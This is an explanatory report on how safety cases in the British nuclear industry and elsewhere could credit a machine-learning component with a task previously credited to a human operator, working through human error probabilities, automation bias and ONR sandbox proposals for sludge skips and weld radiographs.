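# Crediting a machine-learning component in a safety case in place of a human operator

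## Safety cases and machine-learning components

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms prepare safety cases, as do armed forces and medical device makers. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), the practice grew out of disasters, notably the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, which led to the recommendation that operating companies argue explicitly that their systems are safe.

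Many safety cases depend on a person to do a task, such as an inspector spotting a crack, a controller noticing that two aircraft are converging, or a driver braking. When the claimed level of risk depends on how well the person does the task, the safety case credits that person. A machine-learning component is a system part whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that such components now match or exceed human experts in tasks as different as medical diagnosis and marine life monitoring, but that some have failed in ways that killed people. In a substitution, a credited task moves from the person to the component, and the safety claim then depends on the component.

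The British nuclear industry divides roles unusually clearly. *Safety cases*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's June 2026 guide for its inspectors, assigns ownership of the safety case to the dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for the site. The dutyholder may buy in analysis from contractors, but it must understand the argument and be able to run the plant by it. The inspectors then assess whether the case is adequate. The site licence requires an adequate case for any operation that may affect safety, and the dutyholder normally reviews the whole case at least every ten years.

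A safety case can still be badly argued. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan, killing 14 service personnel. Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss described safety cases written to show that an aircraft was safe rather than to find what might make it unsafe. Operators at the Nimrod's base, RAF Kinloss, did not know that the original safety case existed.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

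A claim is a statement that the dutyholder asserts to be true, evidence is the facts that support it, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the two. In an invented and much simplified example, a plant has welded cooling pipes, and the top claim is that no pipe will burst before the next inspection. Three narrower claims support it: a crack less than 5 millimetres deep cannot grow into a burst in that time, the inspector who reads the ultrasonic scans finds the deeper cracks, and the maintenance team repairs every weld that the inspector rejects. The evidence for the first claim is fracture calculations and tests on sample pipes, for the second it is results from a trial on welds with known cracks, and for the third it is maintenance records. In the argument, the dutyholder has to explain why the three claims together are enough for the top one, and why the trial welds resemble the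 welds in the plant.

ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), which the 2026 guide replaced, contains a rule that is still useful: every claim needs evidence, and evidence has no value until someone links it to a claim. For example, a crack detector's high accuracy score on another plant's welds does not support a safety case until someone links it to one of the case's claims.

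The safety case depends on how often the inspector misses a deep crack. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protective function fails when it is needed, and for the inspector a "demand" is a weld with a deep crack. Suppose that two of the plant's 2,000 welds have deep cracks, and that the inspector misses one such crack in twenty. On average, 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 cracked welds stay in service after each round of inspection. Suppose also that a leak detector shuts the line down before a leaking crack becomes a burst, but fails once in a hundred demands. If every missed crack would otherwise end in a burst, the plant can expect 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 bursts per round. Replacing the inspector with something that misses one crack in ten would double this to 0.002, even with the same leak detector.

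Engineers call this layering of protections defence in depth. Harm follows only if several layers fail. Multiplying their failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently, so the cracks the inspector tends to miss must not also be the ones that leak too slowly for the detector. The inspector's figure of one in twenty is a human error probability, which analysts have specific methods for estimating.

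A missed detection is a failure to report a hazard that is present, such as a crack, and a false alarm is a report of a hazard that is absent. False alarms can also cause harm. If the inspector wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the sound welds, the maintenance team cuts out and remakes about 40 good welds per round, and each repair exposes workers to some radiation and may introduce a new defect. Designers can often tune the component to favour the error that is easier to recover from, as when a face-recognition lock errs towards refusing entry. On the road, one error may not be easier to recover from than the other. Paterson and colleagues describe a sign detector that misses a stop sign, so that the car enters a junction at speed, and one that wrongly assigns an exit-lane sign to the main carriageway of a motorway, where an abrupt stop may cause a crash.

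Each of these error rates applies to an operating domain, the conditions in which the component is claimed to work, such as certain alloys and wall thicknesses and one model of scanner. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "operational domain model" for much the same idea, and calls it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system will always stay inside its domain. The safety case therefore also has to cover what happens as the system leaves the domain, including when handing control back to a person is impracticable.

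### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), not to zero. The usual reading of this duty comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An employer may forgo a measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* reduces this to two questions: what more could the dutyholder do, and why shouldn't it do it? Whether the dutyholder can afford the measure is irrelevant.

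For familiar hazards, dutyholders usually meet ALARP by adopting relevant good practice, meaning controls that have typically been enough in similar circumstances. ONR does not usually accept less protection than current good practice gives. In novel circumstances, good practice is only a starting point and the dutyholder has to make a more detailed case. Anyone who wants to credit a learned component with an inspector's job will probably have to do this. But under ALARP the dutyholder also needs a reason for leaving out a component that would clearly find more cracks than the inspector does, at modest cost.

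The gross disproportion test is in dispute. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* notes that in 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, and reports a recommendation to the government that the test should instead be what is proportionate. The government replied that it planned to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that some clarifications of risk definitions were over 90 days late. ONR is also revising the principles that its inspectors use to assess safety cases, with the final text due in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to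 shape new regulatory principles* (2026). A softer test would lower the amount a dutyholder must spend on safety, but the dutyholder would still need to know how often the component fails, because both versions of the test depend on an estimate of the reduction in risk.

### What changes when behaviour comes from data

Engineers build a conventional safety program from a specification of its correct behaviour for any input. They derive a design from the specification, write code to the design, and can trace the code back to the requirement it serves. If the program fails, the fault lies somewhere in that chain, and in principle the engineers can find and remove it. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for ONR, describes where this process does not work for machine learning.

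It fails first at the specification. Nobody can write down exactly which patterns in an ultrasonic scan are cracks. NCC Group observes that if someone could, an ordinary program could probably do the job. The developers instead have a short requirement ("find cracks of 5 millimetres or more") and a collection of labelled scans. The collection becomes the real specification, including any gaps and wrong labels, and may not match what the designers intended.

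The developers hold a set of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), in which each x is an input, such as an image, and each y is its label. They assume that some unknown function f gives the correct label, y = f(x). Training adjusts the parameters of another function, h, to reduce the loss, a measure of how far h is from f on the examples. The safety claim, however, is about inputs that the component will meet in service, and those are not in the set. A small loss shows that h is close to f on the examples, but not where the two differ on other inputs.

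If a trained component misses cracks close to the edge of a weld, its developers have no faulty line of code to correct. They can add more scans of edge cracks and retrain it, but this changes its behaviour on every input, including those it used to get right. For all but the simplest models, nobody can predict how the behaviour will change, so the developers have to repeat all the testing. NCC Group considers it effectively impossible to remove every error. The failures are still systematic in principle, because a fixed model gives the same wrong output each time it receives the same input. But nobody can in practice describe in advance which inputs will cause failures, so NCC Group finds it more practical to treat them as if they were random.

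Testing provides only limited evidence that a machine-learning component is safe. A single frame of high-definition video contains over six million numbers, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible frames. If the component's output always changed gradually with its input, they could test frames at intervals and infer the results in between. But a learned model's output can jump between two very similar inputs, so correct results on similar frames are weak evidence that the model will handle an untested frame correctly.

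In the British nuclear industry, the justification for a computer-based safety system has two legs, and machine learning causes problems for both. The first leg is production excellence, which means demonstrating that developers followed sound practice at every stage to prevent faults and catch any that got in. Machine-learning practices are young and still changing, and following them does less to prevent errors because developers don't turn the design intent into a traceable design. The second leg is independent checking. Analysts can still prove that the code running the model will not crash, but they can often test the trained model only as a black box.

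### Fixed single-task models and the rest

These difficulties are smallest for a model that developers train for one task on labelled examples before deployment and then leave unchanged. Most present proposals to credit a component concern models of this sort, as do the assurance methods. Paterson and colleagues designed theirs primarily for models trained offline on labelled data, such as image classifiers, and set large language models aside. Such models are easier to assess because labels let an assessor count missed detections and false alarms, and having a single task makes it clear what counts as a miss. Because the model stays fixed, the assessor tests the same model that goes into service.

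A continuously learning model lacks the last of these advantages. It updates itself using operational data, which helps if conditions drift, but its owner would have to show that every possible change is safe. NCC Group considers this infeasible in most cases and assumes fixed models for most of its study.

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, raise a different problem, and it is not mainly a lack of ability. Their output is open-ended, so there is often no list of right answers to score it against, and NCC Group warns that they produce plausible but wrong statements which developers cannot in general eliminate. A company could freeze one version, confine it to weld scans and count its errors like any other classifier's. It would then be relying on training data that an outside supplier chose for other purposes. The nuclear uses that NCC Group lists for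 generative models are mostly of another kind, such as summarising plant data or drafting safety documents, and a person can check a draft before anyone relies on it. (ONR's 2026 guide asks dutyholders to disclose any use of AI in preparing a safety case, which is a separate matter from crediting AI in the plant.)

### From a person to a component

NCC Group concludes that a learned component cannot at present achieve the same reliability as conventional software, for instance in its probability of failure on demand. Its reasons mostly concern what developers can demonstrate. Without a full specification, and with tests that cover so few of the possible inputs, they could not justify claiming a very low probability of failure even if the component achieved it. NCC Group still considers that the component may be justifiable under ALARP if it removes more risk than it adds and the remaining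 risk is tolerable.

Conventional software is an odd comparison for a machine-learning component that replaces a person. Like the component, a weld inspector has no complete specification, and nobody can trace a crack the inspector misses to a decision in the inspector's design. Safety cases still credit inspectors. McDermid and colleagues argue, however, that people understand context, which lets them fill in details nobody wrote down, and that in an autonomous system the machine has to make the decisions about those details instead.

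Before a machine-learning component can replace a person as the basis for a claim in a safety case, the dutyholder must presumably show that the component does the named task well enough throughout its operating domain. "Well enough" might mean as well as the inspector being replaced, the average inspector, or the best one, and someone has to specify how many test scans it would take to tell. The inspector may also have been doing useful things that no claim mentions. Evidence that was good on the day of approval must also still hold after the first change of scanner.

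## What a safety case claims for a human operator

To find out whether a safety case credits an operator, an assessor can assume that the operator always fails and recalculate the risk. If the risk is still no higher than the claimed level, the case does not credit the operator. Otherwise, the increase in risk measures how much the case credits the operator.

Suppose that a plant's main cooling pump stops 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average. An alarm sounds in the control room and the operator should start the standby pump, but fails to do so with a probability of 0.05. An automatic system should then shut the plant down, and fails with a probability of 0.001. If the two failures are independent, harm occurs at a frequency of

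0.1 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000005 a year,

or five in a million. If the operator always failed, the frequency would be 0.1 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 a year, or a hundred in a million, so the credit is worth a factor of 20. A dutyholder who has to show a frequency below ten in a million cannot do it without the operator.

A plant can benefit from operator actions that its safety case does not credit. GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 15.4* (2025), a submission to British regulators about a small reactor, so far credits no human action in its deterministic analysis, the part of a safety case that assumes particular faults and shows that the plant withstands them. GE Hitachi still wants operators to respond to those faults, because a good response can make them less severe and avoid needless demands on the safety equipment. A bad response could make them worse, so the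 company has to analyse operators' errors even where it does not credit their successes.

Safety also depends on tasks done outside emergencies. ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, also covers the technician who miscalibrates a sensor, so that a safety system does not work when needed, and the worker who causes a fault by opening the wrong valve. A weld inspector's mistake is much like the technician's, because a missed crack can stay hidden until the pipe comes under unusual load.

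### When an operator action earns credit

ONR accepts a claim on an operator's response only if the operator has enough time, enough information to diagnose the fault, a written procedure and suitable training. The dutyholder must also analyse the task and show, with evidence, that the action is feasible and sufficiently reliable. For the standby pump, the analysis would cover how the operator notices that the main pump has stopped, decides what to do, starts the right pump and confirms that water is flowing. Even if the operator knows the procedure well, the claim would be weaker if the alarm also sounded for many harmless reasons, because the operator might not realise that the pump had stopped.

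The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a more prescriptive method. *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a chapter of the NRC staff's plan for reviewing applications, applies to "important human actions", meaning those that the safety analysis credits or that matter most to risk. One trigger for a review is a plant's request to have a person do something that automatic equipment used to do, which is the reverse of the substitution this report considers.

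The applicant first compares the time available, which comes from an engineering analysis of the fault, with the time required. The time required is the sum of the operator's steps, such as acknowledging the alarm, finding the procedure and starting the pump. The applicant may assume only the alarms and displays that would still work during the fault, and normally only the smallest crew that the plant's operating rules allow. The applicant must also leave a margin for mistakes. One margin that NRC accepts is the longest time an operator would need to recover from any single credible error. If the plant can go 40 minutes without the pump, the operator needs 12 minutes and the slowest recovery takes 10, the operator would finish within 22 minutes even after one error. NRC staff would still look closely at this claim, because the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes.

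People who did not do the analysis then check it, for example by walking through the steps on a mock-up. Finally, all the plant's crews perform the action in real time on a full simulator. Their average time must be no longer than the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. If the crews cannot pass, the NRC tells the applicant to consider automation. After approval, the plant must monitor whether its operators keep the skill.

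British nuclear practice largely avoids relying on operators in the first half-hour of a fault. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the regulator, ONR, expects faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes to trigger safety systems automatically, and expects those systems to need no human help for about 30 minutes after they start. Operators may start a safety system themselves, but the design should prevent them from cancelling one that is acting correctly. The rule exists because power reactors are complex and can fail in many ways, so operators need time to work out what has happened. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests similar minimum times of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere on the site.

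The 30-minute rule is a cautious assumption for analysing design-basis faults, the faults that engineers design the plant to withstand. When a dutyholder estimates the probability of accidents, ONR wants a realistic time instead. Dutyholders with simpler plants may argue that the rule has little value for them.

Because of such rules, the tasks that reactor safety cases leave to people are mostly slow. A machine-learning component's speed has little benefit in these tasks, so the case for using one would have to depend on how accurately it diagnoses the fault.

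### Alarms in process plants and drivers on the road

Chemical plants and refineries often credit an operator's response to an alarm as an independent protection layer, a safeguard that should work even if the others fail. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, treats the operator in such cases as part of the safety system. According to HSE's *Control systems*, analysts typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one in every ten times it is needed. HSE treats plants separately if their designers took exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and their managers keep these under review.

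HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* allows at most a tenfold risk reduction for a "low integrity" function, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.1. This credit has conditions. Every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether companies do enough to make sure that the response succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and points out that the instrument behind the alarm has to work too. If the sensor works on 98 per cent of demands and the operator responds correctly to 90 per cent of the alarms that sound, the alarm and operator together succeed on 0.98 × 0.90 = 88 per cent of demands, which is less than the 90 per cent claimed.

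Car makers credit drivers differently. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines controllability as the ability of the driver or other people on the road to avoid harm when a system fails. If the power steering cuts out, for instance, most drivers can still hold the car in its lane. The standard puts a failure in class C1 if at least 99 per cent of people could usually avoid the harm, in C2 if at least 90 per cent could, and in C3 if fewer could.

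Engineers combine the controllability class, rather than a numerical reliability for the driver, with the severity of the harm and the share of driving time in which the failure would be dangerous. The result sets how rigorously they must develop the system, from level A up to level D. A failure that could kill people in everyday driving requires level D if it is in C3, level C if it is in C2 and level B if it is in C1. The manufacturer can therefore use a less demanding development process when the driver is better able to control the failure.

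The evidence for drivers is also weaker than for operators in a nuclear plant. Drivers have no procedure to follow and no training for the particular fault, and the manufacturer cannot choose who they are. ISO 26262 suggests a trial in which 20 ordinary drivers face the failure. If all 20 cope, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that at least 85 per cent of drivers would, because if only 85 per cent could, the probability of all 20 coping would be 0.85²⁰, or about 0.04. Under the standard, this result counts as support for class C2, although C2 requires 90 per cent. The manufacturer cannot credit a driver at all if the car drives itself with nobody ready to take over.

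### How analysts estimate human error probabilities

The 0.05 in the pump example is a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails a defined task when it is called for. Human reliability analysis is the set of methods for producing such numbers. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) describes a method that analysts for the NRC use. The method divides a task into diagnosis, which covers all the thinking, and action, such as pressing a button. The nominal error probability is 0.001 for an action and, in the method's 2005 manual, 0.01 for a diagnosis.

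The analyst then multiplies each nominal value by factors for the conditions in which the person works. There are eight of these:

- the time available
- stress
- the complexity of the task
- experience and training
- procedures
- the design of the controls and displays
- fitness for duty
- work processes, such as how well one shift briefs the next

If the pump fault is highly complex to diagnose and everything else is normal, the manual's multiplier for the diagnosis is 5. The diagnosis then fails with probability 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, and the action fails with probability 0.001. The chance that at least one fails is 0.05 + 0.001 − (0.05 × 0.001), or about 0.051.

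Multiplying can also give absurd results. Barely adequate time multiplies the error probability of a diagnosis by 10, high stress by 2 and high complexity by 5. Together they multiply 0.01 by 100, which would make failure certain. When several conditions are bad, SPAR-H therefore uses

P = N × F / (N × (F − 1) + 1),

where N is the nominal value and F is the product of the multipliers. With N = 0.01 and F = 100, the result is about 0.5. Whaley and colleagues also warn analysts not to count one difficulty twice, for example by penalising a task for being complex and again for the extra time that its complexity takes.

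Most error probabilities for responses to a fault lie between 0.1 and 0.0001. They come mainly from models, because there are few records of real failures. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2015) reports that in 2004 one of its working groups called the scarcity of data on human performance a significant challenge. ONR warns that plant records may under-report failures. An NRC report on the modelling methods describes a lack of consistency among the analysts who use them. HPOG's *Guidance on Quantified Human Reliability Analysis* (2020), written for the oil and gas industry, notes that analysts often use error probabilities without sufficient justification. When a dutyholder compares a component with an operator, the component's error rate may therefore be counted while the operator's is modelled.

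#### Why analysts set lower limits

An analyst who multiplies enough favourable factors can arrive at an error probability of one in a million or less. Whaley and colleagues suggest a minimum of one in 100,000 for a single task. They point out that men aged 40 to 50 die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour. That risk is negligible next to an error probability of one in 100. But an analyst who claims an error probability of one in a million for an hour's task has left out a cause of failure as likely as all the others combined, and many other causes are also unlisted.

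Operators may fail even with several hours to act, because they can make an early mistake that prevents recovery or never question their first diagnosis. During the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, operators had many hours and still made mistakes.

Claims on several people raise a related difficulty, because their errors are often not independent. The probability that both an operator and a supervisor fail is

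P(both fail) = P(operator fails) × P(supervisor fails, given that the operator has failed).

Suppose the operator and the supervisor would each fail 5 per cent of the time when working alone. If their failures were independent, the probability that both fail would be 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If the supervisor tends to accept the operator's diagnosis, and so misses half of the operator's errors, the probability is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, ten times as high. Whaley and colleagues trace this dependence mainly to a shared misunderstanding of the situation. Dependence is likely, for instance, when a checker knows and trusts the operator, stands next to the operator and has no form to fill in.

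NRC guidance from 2005 suggested a minimum probability of about 0.00001 for combinations of errors unless the analyst could justify a lower one. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) found no agreed practice on such limits and several problems with applying them automatically. A fixed minimum gives the same value to an accident in which operators have two chances to recover and one in which they have five. It can also count one cause twice. If a heart attack with a probability of 0.00001 would lead to two accident sequences, and the analyst assigns 0.00001 to each, the total is 0.00002. And a minimum doesn't show a plant how to help its operators do better. Presley and colleagues still accept the reasons for having limits, since the methods leave out factors such as a poor safety culture that can affect every action in a sequence.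 In Britain, ONR invites its inspectors to examine any claim below 0.00001, whether for one action or a combination.

These limits make it easier for a learned component to replace the operator in a safety case. NCC Group doubted that developers could justify a very low failure probability for such a component, but a safety case rarely claims one that low for a person. In the pump example, developers would have to show that a component taking over the operator's task had a failure probability no higher than 0.05.

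### Telling substitution from advice and from a second check

Software can become part of an operator's task in several ways, and a company's name for the arrangement does not always show which one applies. Asking whether the safety claim fails if the component is wrong is a better guide.

The plant could install a component that has learned to diagnose pump faults from vibration and flow data. If the component only recommends an action, and the operator always diagnoses the fault from the instruments as well, a wrong recommendation leaves the operator's error probability at 0.05, so the claim of five in a million still holds when the component is wrong.

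The component could instead check the operator's choice afterwards and warn of mistakes. If the dutyholder takes no credit for this check, the claim again holds even if the component fails. But the dutyholder might assume that the component catches nine out of ten operator errors, and claim a lower frequency of 0.5 in a million. That figure does not hold if the component catches fewer errors, so the dutyholder needs evidence for the assumed catch rate, even though the operator still does the original task.

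In a substitution, the component selects which pump to start. The dutyholder then has to replace the operator's failure probability of 0.05 in the calculation with the component's.

#### The Sellafield sludge skips

Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, has radioactive sludge to put into storage skips. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a trial project whose cases include proposed software to advise operators on how much to put in each skip. A camera would film drops of sludge as they land. A neural network would trace the outline of each drop, and further calculations would use the change in its shape to estimate how easily the sludge flows. The operator would receive this estimate as a number, and qualified staff would decide how far to fill the skip. The developers have not yet collected the training data, which will probably come from dropping materials with known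 properties on a test rig.

Suppose the software reports runny sludge as stiff. If the staff also have a laboratory sample, or a fill limit that is safe for even the runniest sludge, the claim that the skip is safely filled still holds and the software is giving advice. If they have only the software's number, the claim fails, and the software is making the judgement even though a person makes the final decision. ONR calls the output advisory but does not describe what other information the staff would have. It also cites a potential saving of £100 million to £500 million from the software, part of which may depend on filling skips further than a limit for the runniest sludge would allow. In that case, the staff would be relying on the software's number.

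The preliminary accuracy target suggests that the developers expect something else to catch errors. They want the software to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. If it always did, the middle of the three readings would always be correct, and staff could use that one. But if the software has a two-thirds chance of being right about each drop, independently of the others, at least two of the three readings will be wrong in 7 sets out of 27. The middle reading could therefore be wrong about a quarter of the time. That error rate might be acceptable in advice to someone who has other information, but it would be a very weak basis for a safety claim.

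#### Different errors can give different answers

In another proposal for nuclear waste, a component replaces a manual step by identifying certain items visually, and a separate gamma detector then measures their radioactivity. If the component picks out a harmless item, the detector can correct the mistake. But if the detector measures only the items picked out, nothing corrects the component when it overlooks a radioactive one, so for missed detections the component is a substitute for the person. Its detection performance is currently about 80 per cent, whereas the existing process, which combines human inspection with gamma checks, has sent no items to the wrong place, according to ONR.

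A similar problem arises in a proposal for X-ray films of welds. The component sorts the films, and a radiographer examines those it flags as having significant defects but only a sample of those it clears. If the sample is one film in ten, no person sees nine out of ten of the defects that the component misses. The proposal keeps a radiographer, but the component replaces them for most of the welds.

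### Supervisors who cannot correct the component in time

Arrangements in which the component acts and a person supervises are the hardest to classify. The person is formally in charge, in some cases because the law requires it. But the safety claim holds despite the component's errors only if the supervisor notices and corrects them in time. The NRC's comparison of the time available with the time required also applies here.

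A car is travelling at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres per second, towards a stationary vehicle. The driving software normally starts to brake 80 metres away, but this time it does not. With hard braking the car needs about 48 metres to stop, so the driver has 32 metres, or just over a second, to realise that the software should have braked and to press the pedal. Many drivers would need longer, but a driver who brakes much earlier is driving the car rather than supervising the software.

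People can fail even when they have time and are paying attention. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a highly reliable self-driving system on a test track for about half an hour. The car in front then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag in the lane, which the system did not avoid. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, but 21 of the 76 (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the obstacle, apparently expecting the car to deal with it.

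Automated suggestions can also mislead experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Correct suggestions helped the radiologists, so these gaps overstate the harm that wrong suggestions did compared with working unaided. Still, the most experienced radiologists failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions.

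Training in AI use does not necessarily prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to judge AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. Those given sound recommendations scored 85 per cent on average, while those given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73 per cent. The trial was small and used written cases, so the size of the effect may well differ in a hospital or a control room.

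ONR calls this problem human-system dependence and expects dutyholders to look for it wherever a person might rely too much on automatic equipment. Suppose that the pump component gives the wrong answer on 10 per cent of demands. A supervisor who misses 5 per cent of its errors reduces the combined failure probability to 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. If the supervisor can never correct it in time, the combined probability stays at 0.1, and the accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001, or ten in a million a year. This is twice the original figure, and it depends entirely on the component.

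Over-reliance can also undermine a claim when the component only gives advice. Suppose that good advice cuts the operator's error probability from 0.05 to 0.02, but that wrong advice, which comes one time in ten, raises it to 0.5. The operator's overall error probability is then

(0.9 × 0.02) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.068.

The accident frequency rises from 5 to 6.8 in a million per year, although the advice helps on nine demands out of ten. A dutyholder who wants to keep claiming 0.05 for the operator would need to run simulator trials in which the component gives wrong advice without warning, and count how often crews correct it in time.

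## The argument for substitution, premise by premise

To credit a component with a task that the safety case used to credit to a person, a dutyholder needs seven premises:

1. The dutyholder has identified everything that the person contributed to safety.
2. The component or another provision covers each of those contributions.
3. The performance target comes from a justified comparison.
4. The component meets the target in its operating domain, with a stated level of confidence.
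5. The rest of the system tolerates the component's failures, and these are sufficiently independent of failures in the other protections.
6. All of this will stay true while the component is in service.
7. The remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and someone answers for it.

Small doubts about separate premises add up. A dutyholder that is 95 per cent sure of each premise, with independent doubts, can be only about 70 per cent sure of all seven (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). Few dutyholders could honestly quantify their confidence that they had identified everything a person did. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates at the consultancy Adelard, regard calculating confidence as a research topic. They expect engineers in many situations to work qualitatively instead, addressing each doubt until they judge that it is no longer significant.

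If a premise is false, the dutyholder can sometimes still make the substitution by narrowing the claim or keeping the human operator for part of the task.

### The weld-radiograph proposal

ONR's trial project, which also covered the Sellafield sludge skips, ran from September 2025 to March 2026. It was a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work through a proposal before anyone seeks permission to use it. Two of the companies, Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company (the builder of the Hinkley Point C power station), are considering software that reads radiographs of welds. A radiographer now examines the films for pores, wormholes (long gas cavities) and lack of fusion, where the weld metal has not bonded with the adjacent metal. A missed defect could let radioactive material leak.

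The proposal has two learned components. The first sorts films into "cleared" and "with defects", and the second sorts the defects into "acceptable" and "actionable". The companies are developing the software in-house, and the models stay fixed after training. The target is to detect 90 per cent of actionable defects with 95 per cent confidence, which ONR describes as the current industry standard.

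ONR gives two accounts of the radiographer's remaining role. In the first, already described, the radiographer reviews every film with an actionable defect and a few cleared ones. In the second, the radiographer reviews only a sample of the software's decisions. The difference matters most for false alarms. Under the first arrangement, the radiographer can stop an unnecessary repair, but under the second most false alarms would lead to one. The first account does not mention films whose defects the second component has judged acceptable, so the radiographer might never see a serious defect that the software found but misjudged.

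The participants drafted parts of a mock safety case with three main claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them initially, and the system will meet them in the future. ONR found no fundamental reason the proposal would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it states that its findings are not a formal regulatory position and that much depends on the detailed design. The finding removes an objection in principle but is not evidence that the software reads films well enough.

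### What the radiographer contributes

Whether the requirements are "sufficiently defined" depends on what the radiographer has been doing besides finding and judging defects. Suppose the radiographer also rejects films that are too pale to show a defect and has them retaken, but nobody recorded this as a safety task. The software receives the same pale film, finds no defect and clears the weld. If the developers tested the software only on good films, their detection rate would be correct, but the plant would be less safe than before. When the first premise is false, the dutyholder can do everything else properly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

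Designers can miss such things even when they look for them. Paterson and colleagues mention software that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. Its deployment revealed hazards that nobody had identified during design, including cases in which the software correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the tissue. Those cases would count as successes in a measure of accuracy.

Once the dutyholder knows that someone has to reject pale films, the second premise is easier to satisfy. An automatic exposure check or the technician who takes the films could do it. If neither is good enough, the radiographer can keep that part of the job while the component takes over the rest. The proposal still works in that case, though it saves less money.

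### The target of 90 per cent

A test demonstrates 90 per cent detection at 95 per cent confidence if a component with a true detection rate below 90 per cent would have at most a 5 per cent chance of doing as well. The true rate could still be close to 90 per cent, so the safety case has to allow for the component missing one actionable defect in ten.

An industry standard for inspection does not show how well the inspectors perform, and ONR does not report what share of defects the companies' radiographers find. If they find 96 in 100, a component that finds 90 meets the target but misses two and a half times as many defects as they do. If they find 80, the same component halves the number of misses. Without a justified figure for human performance, the dutyholder can claim that the component detects 90 per cent of defects, but not that the plant is at least as safe as before. The dutyholder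 might still have a case if its fracture and leak calculations show that the plant can tolerate one missed defect in ten, but it should present that case as an argument from absolute risk.

An overall percentage also hides differences between types of defect. Suppose a test set has 80 pores and 20 lack-of-fusion defects. A component that finds all the pores but only half of the lack-of-fusion defects scores 90 per cent. Lack-of-fusion defects are usually more dangerous than pores because they are flat and can grow like cracks. A separate target for each type would avoid this problem, although the developers would need more examples of the rare types.

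The developers also have to decide whether the target applies to each component or to the pair. If each component handles 90 per cent of actionable defects correctly, and their errors are independent, the pair handles 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent correctly. For the pair to reach 90 per cent, each component must handle about 95 per cent correctly.

### Tests without sound welds

According to ONR, the developers trained and tested the models on images of each type of defect, with no "normal" images in either set. This leaves a large gap in the evidence for the fourth premise. A component that reported an actionable defect on every film would be useless, but it would detect 100 per cent of the defects in such a test.

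The missing figure is the false alarm rate on sound welds. Suppose that 1,000 films include 20 with actionable defects, and that the software detects 18 of them. If it also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other 980 films, it flags 18 + 49 = 67 films, which the radiographer can easily check. If the false alarm rate is 60 per cent, it flags 606. The radiographer then saves little time and may start to dismiss the software's reports, including the correct ones. If the radiographer checks only a sample, most of the 588 false alarms lead to unnecessary repairs.

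The gap also makes the detection figure less reliable. A classifier typically gives each film a score, and the developers choose a threshold above which it reports a defect. Lowering the threshold finds more defects but raises more false alarms. Because the test included no sound welds, the developers cannot tell how many false alarms a low threshold would cause. If the software raises too many in service, they will want to raise the threshold, and the 90 per cent detection rate they measured at the old one will no longer apply.

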